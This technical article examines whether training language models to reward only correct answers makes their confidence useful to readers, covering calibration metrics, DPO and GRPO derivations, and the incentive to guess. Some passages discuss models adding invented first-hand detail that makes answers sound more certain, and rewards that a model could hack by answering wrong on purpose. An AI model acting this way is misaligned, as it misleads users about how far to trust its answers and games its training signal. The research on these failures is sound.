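# Correctness-only training and the calibration of language models: does rewarding only true answers make confidence useful to users?

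## Accuracy, confidence and what makes confidence useful

People ask language models questions that they cannot answer themselves and often cannot check. They have to decide whether to believe the model based on its answer and how confident it seems. Developers can train a model to be right more often, and much current training rewards only correct answers. Will the confidence of a model trained this way help users decide whether to believe it?

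Correctness-only training is finetuning (further training of an already trained model) in which an answer's reward depends only on whether it is correct. The reward does not depend on how sure the answer sounds or how anyone reacts to it. The reader is whoever uses the answer without knowing the truth. In experiments, the reader is often a second language model standing in for a person. Some researchers call the reader the "listener".

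Accuracy, the share of answers that are right, describes a whole batch of answers, while the reader has to decide about one. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, make the point with two models that are each right 90% of the time. If one of them sounds less sure when it is wrong, its errors come with a warning, and the other model's errors look just like its correct answers. They also went through the public reports on nine recent models or model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The reports gave results on dozens of benchmarks, and none said whether the model's confidence matched its correctness. (They offer this as an illustration, not a full survey. OpenAI's older GPT-4 report did include such a measurement.)

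### Where to read a model's confidence

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens gives the probability of the whole answer. Longer answers tend to have lower probabilities simply because they have more tokens, so researchers often use the geometric mean of the token probabilities instead, $p(y \mid x)^{1/T}$ for an answer $y$ of $T$ tokens to a question $x$.

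Every answer has a token probability, without anyone having to ask for it. This number is less reliable than it looks, because it depends on the text that comes before the answer. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) took answers that five open models had given to questions from four datasets and measured the token probability of the same answers after different prompts. The average was 0.149 after the question alone and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answers.

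Another approach is to ask the same question many times, with some random sampling, and count how often the replies agree. If eight replies out of ten name the same city, the agreement is 80%. Replies can mean the same thing in different words, so the researcher has to group them by meaning first, as *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) does. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) explains the intuition that a confident model should give stable answers. Stable answers can still be false, because a model that has learned a popular misconception may repeat it every time.

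The model can also state its confidence, either as a number ("I am 80% sure") or in words ("I'm fairly sure"). This stated confidence can differ from the token probabilities, and one can be well calibrated when the other is not. Which one appears better calibrated can even depend on how they are measured. In 8 of Kim and Kang's 20 combinations of model and dataset, changing the prompt before the answer changed which one appeared better calibrated.

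Conveyed confidence is how sure the reader takes the model to be, based on its numbers, hedges, tone and detail together. *LACIE* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) distinguishes explicit markers of confidence, such as numbers and phrases like "I'm very sure that", from implicit ones, such as an authoritative tone or extra detail. Some of the detail in the models' answers was invented. A model answering a film question might add that it remembered seeing the movie on the big screen, which makes the answer sound like first-hand knowledge. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers and colleagues, 2024) reports that longer explanations raised people's confidence in answers that were no more accurate.

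Chatbot users normally see only the text, not the token probabilities or the answers the model would have given on other tries. Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, therefore define calibration by the forecasts readers make from the text. For example, a doctor might read a model's note on a patient, forecast a 60% chance of condition A, and choose a treatment based on that forecast. The model is calibrated for that doctor if conditions the doctor gives a 60% chance turn out to be present about 60% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. The same text could be calibrated for one reader but not for another.

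### Calibration, discrimination and the scores for them

Confidence is calibrated when it matches frequency, so that answers given 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. The usual score is expected calibration error (ECE). The researcher sorts the answers into $M$ bins of similar confidence, finds the gap in each bin between average confidence and accuracy, and averages the gaps:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

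Here $B_m$ is the set of answers in bin $m$ and $N$ is the number of answers. An ECE of zero is best. The result depends on the bins, and researchers choose them differently. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, use ten bins weighted by size, as in the formula. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues use nine, give every bin equal weight and leave out the cases where the model gave no answer. ECE values from the two papers are therefore not directly comparable.

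Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect separation. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues list AUROC among their calibration metrics, but it depends only on the order of the scores. As Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note, a model that inflates every confidence by the same amount keeps the same AUROC.

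The Brier score responds to both properties. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence $q$ and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. If an answer's true chance of being right is $p$, the expected score is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The first term on the right is zero only when $q = p$, so a model minimises its expected score by stating the true probability. A score with this property is called a proper scoring rule. The second term does not depend on the stated probability and is largest when an answer's chance of being right is near one half.

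Abstention is declining to answer, for instance by saying "I don't know". When a reader accepts some answers and rejects others, precision is the share of accepted answers that are right, and recall is the share of right answers that the reader accepts. Overconfidence lowers precision because the reader accepts more wrong answers, while too much hedging lowers recall.

### One hundred questions

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. On 60 of them its answer has a 90% chance of being right, and on the other 40 it has a 30% chance. On average it gets 54 of the first group right and 12 of the second, so its accuracy is 66%. The reader cannot tell from the answers alone which group a question belongs to.

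Suppose a reader gains 1 point by accepting a right answer, loses 4 by accepting a wrong one, and gets 0 by checking elsewhere. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, accepting it gains the reader $p - 4(1-p)$ points on average, which is positive only when $p$ is above 0.8. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) propose scoring benchmarks the same way. To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence of $t$, a benchmark should give 1 point for a right answer, give 0 for "I don't know", and deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer, which is 4 points when $t = 0.8$.

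Now suppose three models give the same 100 answers and differ only in the confidence they state, and the reader assumes those confidence levels are accurate.

| Stated confidence | Reader accepts | Reader's total | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% every time | all 100 | −70 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| 66% every time | none | 0 | 0 | 0.22 | 0.50 | undefined | 0 |
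| 90% or 30%, as appropriate | 60 | +30 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.82 |

Accuracy is 66% in every row, and the reader's result runs from a loss of 70 to a gain of 30.

Some real models behave much like the hypothetical one that always gives 95% confidence. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that when instruction-tuned models of 3 to 9 billion parameters were simply asked for their confidence as a percentage, they gave near-maximum values more than 90% of the time, whether or not their answers were right.

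The model that always says 66% is perfectly calibrated, but the reader gains nothing from using it. That is still better than losing 70 points, and the reader does learn that the model is right two times in three, but the 66% doesn't help them judge whether a particular answer is right. *The ACUTE Protocol* (Subramani, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) gives a sharper example. On a task with 50% accuracy, one estimator assigns 0.75 to every right answer and 0.25 to every wrong one, and another assigns 0.5 to every answer. The first separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly but has an ECE of 0.25, while the second has an ECE of 0 despite providing no information about any particular answer.

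Discrimination without calibration can fail the reader too. Suppose a fourth model gives 99% confidence on the 60 easier questions and 85% on the other 40. Its AUROC is still 0.82, but both numbers are above the 80% threshold, so the reader accepts every answer and scores −70 again. Someone with enough graded answers from this model could correct its confidence by reading 99% as 90% and 85% as 30%. If a model gave every answer the same confidence, no such correction could separate the answers more likely to be right from the rest.

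Researchers disagree about whether calibration or discrimination matters more. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful for deployment than calibration, because users can't learn from a ranking what a given number means. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, put discrimination first and warn that ECE hides a lack of it. A reader who takes each number at face value needs both. For a developer deciding what to work on, Yona and colleagues' view seems stronger, because poor calibration is easier to fix afterwards than poor discrimination.

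Drawing on the literature, Yona and colleagues put the typical AUROC of real models on factual questions at 0.70 to 0.85, so the third model in the table is near the top of that range. They also simulated a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.71 that was wrong 25% of the time. Withholding enough doubtful answers to reduce its errors to 5% also removed 52% of its correct answers. At an AUROC of 0.85, the loss was still about 28%. They would rather the model give doubtful answers with an honest hedge, so that readers can decide whether to use them.

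The threshold also depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. If that penalty were 1 point instead of 4, the threshold would drop to 50%. Readers of the 95% model and the 66% model would then both accept everything and gain 32 points, while the reader of the discriminating model would gain 48. Checking elsewhere may also carry a penalty. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows that when an error is penalized by $L$ and an unnecessary refusal by $C$, a model should answer if its chance of being right is at least $(L - C)/(1 + L)$. With $L = 4$ and $C = 2$, that threshold is only 40%.

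In an experiment by Lei and colleagues, the usefulness of current models did not always track their accuracy. They assembled 15,000 questions, half of them unanswerable as posed, and had language models judge how serious a failure on each would be. They then scored 20 models from 0 to 1, weighting errors by seriousness. Gemini 3.5 Flash and MiMo V2.5 answered almost the same share of the answerable questions correctly, 60.6% and 60.5%, but scored 0.82 and 0.75. The gap comes largely from the unanswerable questions, of which Gemini declined 90% and MiMo 82%. GPT-5.6 Sol was far more accurate than GPT-5 on answerable questions (75% against 61%) but scored very slightly lower, because it tried to answer more of the questions it should have declined. The experiment recorded whether each model answered or refused, but not how confident it said it was, so the scores reflect abstention and don't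 show how reliable any stated percentages would have been.

A model can also produce a good confidence signal but fail to use it. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) describes tests in which models could answer or abstain under varying penalties for error. Their stated confidence stayed about the same as the penalties rose, and they would have scored significantly higher had they acted optimally on that confidence.

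### Two ways to train for correctness

Preference tuning trains a model on pairs of responses to the same question and makes the preferred response more likely relative to the other. Direct preference optimization (DPO) is the most relevant version here. In the correctness-only form, the preferred response is the correct one. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues trained a baseline model this way and called it "truthful".

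Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) has the model attempt a question, compares its answer with a key, and makes rewarded attempts more likely. A match usually earns 1 and anything else earns 0. A lucky guess therefore earns the same reward as an answer the model knows, while "I don't know" earns 0, just like a wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues observe that abstaining is never the best response under this kind of scoring.

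Neither objective contains a term for confidence. Damani and colleagues added one by combining the 1-or-0 reward with a Brier score on the model's stated confidence. Their objective still doesn't measure how confident the reader becomes. A model that states an accurate 60% and surrounds it with assured, invented detail gets the same reward as one that states only the 60%, even if the detail leaves the reader nearly certain.

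## How correctness-only training works and what it leaves unspecified

In both preference tuning and reinforcement learning, the model first answers a question several times, and a program marks each answer right or wrong.

### Marking the responses

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues took 10,000 questions from TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions with accepted answers, and sampled ten responses to each from Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They prompted the model for one or two sentences reflecting its confidence and the reasons for its answer, so both right and wrong answers came with plenty of confidence cues.

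Next they had a language model extract the final answer, usually one to three words, from each response. The extraction prompt gave three worked examples, including a response with no answer, for which the correct output was "NONE". An extracted answer counted as correct if it exactly matched one of the phrasings that TriviaQA accepts.

Extracting the answer removes the confidence expressed with it. "I'm certain it's Canberra" and "Canberra, maybe?" both become "Canberra", and the score depends only on that word. Extreme hedging can still lower the score. If a response names two cities without choosing one, the extractor may find no answer to compare with the answer key.

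### Preference tuning step by step

Once the responses to a question are graded, each right response can be paired with each wrong one. If $k$ of $n$ responses are right, there are $k(n-k)$ possible pairs. Ten responses give 25 pairs when five are right, 9 when one is right, and none when all are right or all are wrong.

DPO trains on these pairs. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced it as a way to learn from preferences with a simple loss and no reinforcement learning. The derivation starts from a model that should earn a high reward $r$ without moving far from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model as it was before this training. As *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out, the best possible model for that goal gives response $y$ to question $x$ with probability

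$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The number $\beta$ sets how strongly the goal holds the model near the reference, and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

DPO then assumes that the chance of preferring $y_w$ to $y_l$ is $\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. Both responses answer the same question, so the $Z(x)$ terms cancel. Putting the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of $\pi^*$ and taking the negative logarithm gives the DPO loss:

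$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

The quantity inside $\sigma$ is a margin that measures how much training has raised the probability of the preferred response relative to the other one. In correctness-only training, $y_w$ is always a right response and $y_l$ a wrong one. The loss keeps falling as the margin grows, however large it gets, so the developer has to decide when to stop training. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues trained for at most 250 steps, adjusting a small set of added weights rather than the whole model.

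During training, they measured how often a simulated reader accepted right answers and rejected wrong ones. They used the result to choose which version of a model to keep, but it was not part of the loss. They describe doing this for their models in general. If they also did so for the "truthful" baseline, the simulated reader had some influence on which version they tested, but none on the preferences used to train it.

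### Reinforcement learning step by step

Many developers use group relative policy optimization (GRPO) for reinforcement learning with a 1-or-0 reward. Older methods train a second model, a "critic", to estimate what reward to expect. As the *Compass-Thinker-7B Technical Report* (2025) explains, GRPO has no critic and instead compares each response's reward with those of other responses to the same question.

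The model produces a group of $G$ responses, and each gets a reward $R_i$ of 1 or 0. The response's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. *Failure Makes the Agent Stronger* (2025) writes it out as

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}$$

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and responses with a negative one less likely. When a share $q$ of the group is right, the mean reward is $q$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{q(1-q)}$, so the advantage is $\sqrt{(1-q)/q}$ for each right response and $-\sqrt{q/(1-q)}$ for each wrong one. If half the group is right, the advantages are +1 and −1. A rare success has a large effect. If only one response in ten is right, it gets +3 and each of the other nine gets −1/3.

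The update itself maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\min\!\big(\rho_i \hat{A}_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}},\,1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}})\,\hat{A}_i\big)\right], \qquad \rho_i = \frac{\pi_\theta(o_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(o_i \mid x)}$$

Here $o_i$ is a response and $\rho_i$ is how much more likely it has become since the model produced it. The clipping removes the incentive to move any response's probability too far at once. GRPO also penalizes the model for drifting from the reference model.

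The advantage applies to the whole response, so if "It's Canberra, I'm certain" earns +1, training raises the probability of "I'm certain" as well as "Canberra".

Some versions add other terms to the reward. DAPO, a widely used successor to GRPO, also penalizes overly long responses, according to *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026), so its reward is not strictly correctness-only. But the penalty targets very long responses, not a few words of hedging.

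### One question, four responses

Suppose the question is "What is the capital of Australia?" and the model gives these four responses.

| Response | Description | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It's Canberra, I'm certain." | right and sure | 1 | +1 |
| "Canberra, I think, but I'm not sure." | right and hedged | 1 | +1 |
| "It's Sydney, no doubt about it." | wrong and sure | 0 | −1 |
| "Maybe Sydney? I'm guessing." | wrong and hedged | 0 | −1 |

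The difference between the two wrong responses matters a great deal to a reader who doesn't know the answer, because one is likely to mislead and the other warns the reader to check. Reinforcement learning that rewards only correctness discourages both equally.

Preference tuning based on correctness also treats responses alike if they differ only in confidence. Four responses make six pairs, and correctness gives a preference in four of them. In the other two, the answer is the same and only the confidence differs, so correctness gives no preference.

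Listener-aware training, the main method of Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, fills this gap by basing preferences on both whether the answer is right and whether a simulated reader accepts it. If the reader accepts the confident responses and rejects the hedged ones, the preferences compare as follows.

| Pair | Correctness-only training prefers | Listener-aware training prefers |
|---|---|---|
| right and sure, wrong and sure | right and sure | right and sure |
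| right and hedged, wrong and sure | right and hedged | right and hedged |
| right and sure, wrong and hedged | right and sure | neither |
| right and hedged, wrong and hedged | right and hedged | wrong and hedged |
| right and sure, right and hedged | no pair | right and sure |
| wrong and sure, wrong and hedged | no pair | wrong and hedged |

In the fourth row, the two methods rank the answers in opposite order. When the reader rejects both answers, listener-aware training ranks the wrong one above the right one, because rejecting a wrong answer is the correct decision.

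Taken together, the four correctness pairs don't teach the model whether to sound confident. Preferring "It's Canberra, I'm certain" to "Maybe Sydney? I'm guessing" favors sounding sure, but preferring "Canberra, I think, but I'm not sure" to "It's Sydney, no doubt about it" favors hedging just as strongly.

The DPO loss confirms this. Before training, every margin is zero, so all four pairs contribute equally to the update. Each right response is preferred in two pairs and each wrong response is rejected in two, so the upward and downward pushes on sure responses cancel, as do those on hedged responses. If the sure right response then gained larger margins than the hedged one, its pairs would contribute less, and the hedged one would tend to catch up. This balance depends on having one response of each kind. If most of the right responses in a sample sound sure and most of the wrong ones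 don't, the pushes no longer cancel.

The formula for the best possible model, $\pi^*$, leads to a more general result. If two responses to a question have the same reward, the exponential terms and $Z(x)$ cancel when one probability is divided by the other:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2 \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)} \qquad \text{if } r(x,y_1) = r(x,y_2)$$

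Suppose that before training the model was three times as likely to say "It's Sydney, no doubt about it" as "Maybe Sydney? I'm guessing". With a 1-or-0 reward, the ideal model says both less often, but the ratio is still three to one. The ideal model therefore keeps whatever habits of confidence it had before correctness-only training. Real training only approximates this ideal.

### Questions the model always gets wrong

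If all the sampled responses to a question are wrong, there is no right response to put in a pair, so the question contributes nothing to preference tuning. In reinforcement learning, every reward equals the group average of 0, so every advantage is also 0. *DAPO* (2025) describes the same effect for groups in which every response is right.

If each of ten responses has an independent chance $p$ of being right, all ten are wrong with probability $(1-p)^{10}$. At a 10% success rate, that is $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%.

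| Chance that a response is right | Chance that all ten are wrong | Average responses needed for at least one right and one wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 100 |
| 5% | 60% | 20 |
| 10% | 35% | 10 |
| 20% | 11% | 5 |
| 50% | 0.1% | 3 |

Readers most need a warning on questions that a model nearly always gets wrong, but correctness-only training doesn't reward the model for giving one. A model that wrongly answers "It's Sydney, no doubt about it" ten times out of ten gets the same reward as one that answers "Maybe Sydney? I'm guessing" every time.

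Questions the model always answers correctly also have no effect. If it answers "Canberra, I think, but I'm not sure" every time, the reward doesn't make it sound more confident.

DAPO's developers considered it wasted computation to train on questions where the responses are all right or all wrong, so their method discards these questions and draws more until the batch is full. Their model reached the same performance faster with this change. They also found that the number of questions with all responses right kept rising during training, so without the filter a growing part of each batch would have contributed nothing. The filter makes sense for improving accuracy, but it also means that training concentrates on questions the model sometimes gets right and excludes those it never gets right.

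A developer could instead keep sampling the same question until at least one response is right and one is wrong. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) derives the average number of responses this takes:

$$\mathbb{E}[N] = \frac{1}{p(1-p)} - 1$$

The last column of the table comes from this formula. At a 1% success rate, it takes about 100 responses to get one useful contrast. The method proposed in that paper avoids the need for so many responses by taking one per question, and by design it gives very hard and very easy questions lower priority.

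Sampling more responses would not teach the model to hedge. Suppose a developer collects 100 responses to a hard question and only one is right. Preference tuning can then form 99 pairs, each pairing the right response with a wrong one. None of them compares a confident wrong answer with a hedged wrong answer.

### Why stated confidence earns nothing

Suppose a model gives an answer that has probability $p$ of being right and states a confidence of $c$. The reward is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, so the expected reward is

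$$p \cdot 1 + (1-p)\cdot 0 = p$$

The reward does not include the stated confidence $c$, so an answer earns the same whether the model states 5%, 50% or 99%, whatever the true probability. The three models in the earlier hundred-question example would each earn 66 points on average, including the one that always states 95% and leaves its reader 70 points down.

The proof treats the answer as fixed, which is reasonable when the model states its confidence after answering. If the model has to think about its confidence first, it might notice a mistake and change its answer, which would change $p$. The reward would then favour thinking about confidence, but only because it led to more right answers, and would still not depend on whether $c$ matched $p$.

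A similar argument applies to the training updates. Suppose the model first produces an answer $a$ and then a confidence $c$, and the reward depends only on $a$. The average push on the confidence, given the answer, is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(a)\,\nabla \log \pi(c \mid x,a)\big] = \mathbb{E}_a\Big[R(a)\,\nabla \sum_c \pi(c \mid x,a)\Big] = 0$$

The probabilities of all possible confidence statements always add up to 1, so the gradient of their sum is zero. Replacing the reward with GRPO's advantage doesn't change this, because the advantage also depends only on which answers were right. A single update can still raise or lower confidence by chance, but these changes cancel on average. This cancellation applies only to the part of the model that chooses the confidence once it has an answer. A real model uses the same weights to produce answers and confidence, so learning to answer differently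 can also change the confidence it states.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, place correctness-only training in a wider family of rewards. A reward in this family pays $f(c)$ for a right answer with stated confidence $c$ and $g(c)$ for a wrong one. The expected reward is

$$E(c,p) = p\,f(c) + (1-p)\,g(c)$$

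They define the miscalibration penalty as the expected reward a model loses by stating $c$ when the true probability is $p$:

$$E_{\text{pen}}(c,p) = E(p,p) - E(c,p)$$

Correctness-only training sets $f(c) = 1$ and $g(c) = 0$, so the penalty is $p - p = 0$ for every $c$. Damani and colleagues' reward combines correctness with a Brier score, which makes the penalty $(p-c)^2$. A model that states 95% confidence in an answer with a 30% chance of being right loses 0.42 points on average under that reward and nothing under correctness-only training.

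Tan and colleagues call a reward hackable if a model can gain by getting questions wrong on purpose. They describe correctness-only training as "weakly non-hackable", a term that mostly concerns such deliberate errors rather than the quality of the model's confidence.

Training a model with the Brier score alone can reward it for giving wrong answers. If an answer has a 50% chance of being right, the model's best expected score is −0.25, which it gets by stating 50% confidence. If it instead gives an obviously wrong answer with confidence near 0%, its score is close to 0, which is better. When Tan and colleagues trained models with only the Brier score, accuracy fell almost to zero.

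Correctness-only training has no such loophole, because discarding an answer that has probability $p$ of being right lowers the model's expected reward by $p$. A non-hackable reward must meet three conditions, each of which has a strict and a weak version.

- Higher confidence should earn more on right answers and less on wrong ones. The weak version allows confidence to make no difference.
- Stating the true probability should be the best choice. In the strict version it is the only best choice, while the weak version allows ties.
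- A model that states its true probability should earn more when that probability is higher. In the weak version it only has to earn no less.

Correctness-only training meets the last condition even in its strict form, because an honest model's expected reward is $p$. It meets the other two only in their weak forms, because stating the true probability earns the same expected reward as stating any other number. "Weakly non-hackable" therefore means that the reward gives the model no incentive to report its confidence either honestly or dishonestly.

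Tan and colleagues also arrange rewards on a spectrum from favouring overconfidence to favouring underconfidence, and they put correctness-only training at the overconfident end. By their own definition, it favours neither, because it penalizes neither overstating nor understating confidence. They justify the placement with a family of rewards that penalize overconfidence less than underconfidence. As the family's parameter grows, these rewards approach 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

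This argument doesn't show that correctness-only training favours overconfidence. One could also add a reward that favours underconfidence to the 1-or-0 reward and shrink the added part towards zero, which would leave the same 1-or-0 reward. The experiments support the placement better, since the models trained only for correctness tended to be the most overconfident.

### Why guessing pays

The reward doesn't depend on the model's stated confidence, but it does depend on whether the model answers. A guess with probability $p$ of being right receives an average reward of $p$, while "I don't know" receives 0.

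Suppose the model gives a fifth response to the question about Australia, "I don't know". Two of the five responses are right and get an advantage of about +1.22 each, while the other three get about −0.82 each. Training therefore penalizes "I don't know" exactly as much as "It's Sydney, no doubt about it".

Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best response on any test that gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for everything else, whatever the test-taker believes about the correct answer. At least one of the possible responses is right, so at least one has some chance of scoring, and any chance of scoring is better than a certain 0. They compare this to a multiple-choice exam, where leaving a question blank gives up the chance of a lucky guess.

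In the hundred-question example, the model has a 30% chance of answering each of the 40 harder questions correctly. If it declines them all, its expected test score drops from 66 to 54, but a reader who trusts every answer it gives goes from losing 70 points to gaining 30. The version that scores higher on the test is therefore worse for this reader.

The argument is about scoring in general, so it covers benchmarks as well as training rewards. Kalai and colleagues found in 2025 that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception was WildBench, where a language model grades responses on a scale of 1 to 10 and an abstention could earn partial credit. They argue that adding a few tests for false statements won't help much while the main benchmarks reward guessing. Giving models a search tool doesn't remove the incentive either, since guessing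 still raises the expected score whenever the search finds nothing useful. *Nature* published a version of the argument in 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

The result is correct given its assumptions, but the important one, that abstention always earns 0, doesn't hold for every question. If a question can't be answered as posed and the answer key says "not enough information", a model earns 1 for declining. Tan and colleagues leave open what a model should ideally do in such cases. It could answer "not enough information" with 100% confidence, or it could speculate with confidence near 0% and point out what is missing.

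The result also predicts that models will guess, but not that they will be overconfident. Kalai and colleagues write that an overconfident "best guess" is optimal under this kind of scoring, but the points come from the guess, and the overconfidence adds none. A model that answers all 100 questions and gives accurate confidence levels of 90% or 30% gets the same 66 points as one that always gives 95%. The first model guesses as often as the scoring encourages it to and is still perfectly calibrated.

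The theorem concerns only the choice between answering and abstaining. It doesn't establish the stronger claim, made in a summary of a talk about the work of Kalai and colleagues, that penalizing "I don't know" as much as an error destroys calibration. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their framework leaves out degrees of uncertainty and other ways to express doubt, such as hedging or omitting a dubious detail.

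Training would encourage overconfidence if the grader treated a hedged answer as no answer. "Canberra, I think, but I'm not sure" would then earn 0, and training would directly favor dropping the hedge. Whether this happens depends on the extraction step. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues' extractor looks for an answer anywhere in the response, so an ordinary hedge doesn't reduce the reward.

The incentive to guess is also weaker in training than the theorem might suggest. Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. A random date has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so ten random guesses during training would all be wrong 97% of the time. The reward would then favor neither guessing nor saying "I don't know". A model that guesses birthdays may have picked up the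 habit from questions where guessing works more often, or may have had it before this training began.

In preference tuning, the effect on abstention depends on which responses are paired. An abstention marked as wrong would rank below every right answer, so training would discourage it. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues' training data contained no abstentions, so "I don't know" was never compared with another response.

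In one experiment with six models, correctness-only training did not consistently lead to more guessing. The share of questions on which the model gave no answer rose in three models and fell in three. For example, it rose from 0.8% to 8.9% in the base version of Mistral-7B and fell from 13.8% to 5.5% in the chat version.

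## Why confidence changes during training even though nothing rewards it

Correctness-only training can change a model's confidence even though the reward doesn't depend on confidence. The reward affects how often the model gives each answer, and because the same weights also produce the words around the answer, those words can change too. Different measures of confidence can also change separately. For example, a model might come to give the same answer on every try and still write "I think" before it.

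### Settling on one answer

Suppose a model has two candidate answers, A with a 60% chance of being right and B with a 40% chance. The answer to any single question is fixed, so these chances describe a large group of questions that look alike to the model. If the model answers A with probability $q$, its expected reward is

$$0.6\,q + 0.4\,(1-q) = 0.4 + 0.2\,q$$

This increases linearly with $q$, so the model gets the most reward at $q = 1$, where it always answers A. Its samples then agree 100% of the time, but its accuracy is 60%.

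In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model instead learns to predict the next token of existing text. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. If A is the correct continuation 60% of the time and the model gives it probability $q$, the expected loss is $-0.6\log q - 0.4\log(1-q)$, which is lowest at $q = 0.6$.

| Chance that the model answers A | Expected reward (higher is better) | Expected log loss (lower is better) |
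|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 60% | 0.52 | 0.67 |
| 90% | 0.58 | 0.98 |
| 99% | 0.598 | 1.85 |
| 100% | 0.60 | infinite |

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general version of the argument. It treats the expected reward as a linear programme and concludes that any optimal model puts all its probability on a single correct response. That is slightly too strong, because "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" both earn a reward of 1, so any mixture of the two is also optimal. The conclusion does hold for competing answers with different chances of being right.

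A penalty for drifting from the reference model limits the concentration. By the formula for the ideal model given earlier, a model that started out answering A 60% of the time would end up answering A 92% of the time at $\beta = 0.1$. At $\beta = 0.01$, it would almost never answer B.

Preference tuning concentrates answers too. A is preferred in 60% of the pairs that compare it with B, so the DPO loss is lowest when the margin is $\log(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41. With $\beta = 0.1$, reaching that margin multiplies the odds of A over B by about 58, which raises the model's rate of answering A from 60% to 99%.

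These results are derivations, and the experiments are consistent with them but don't prove them. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) used a 1-or-0 reward to train an 8-billion-parameter model to name one diagnosis per patient, in a dataset where several diagnoses can be acceptable. When they sampled three responses per patient, only 62% of the diagnoses were distinct. When they asked the same trained model to list several diagnoses in one response, 99% were distinct, so it could still produce alternatives. They don't report the 62% figure's equivalent for the model before training, so it is unclear how much of the repetition came from training. Ma and colleagues tracked one model through GRPO training, and its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98.

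Since most readers see only one response, concentration mainly misleads software that uses agreement between responses as a measure of confidence, and people who ask a question again to check the answer. Concentration doesn't force the stated confidence to change, since a model that always answers A could still say it is 60% sure.

### Calibration from pretraining

A model trained with log loss should be fairly well calibrated before any finetuning. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* explains how this calibration could extend from single tokens to whole answers. Suppose that on questions where 70% of a model's samples agree, the most common answer is right only 60% of the time. The model could lower its loss by making that answer a little less likely on all such questions. The paper proves that a model is calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower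 its loss.

The rest of the explanation is less certain. It assumes pretraining finds every such adjustment that is easy to learn. An adjustment should be easy to learn if the model can predict, before writing anything, how its answers to the question will be distributed. Such a prediction is plausible for "What is the capital of France?" but much less so for a long calculation.

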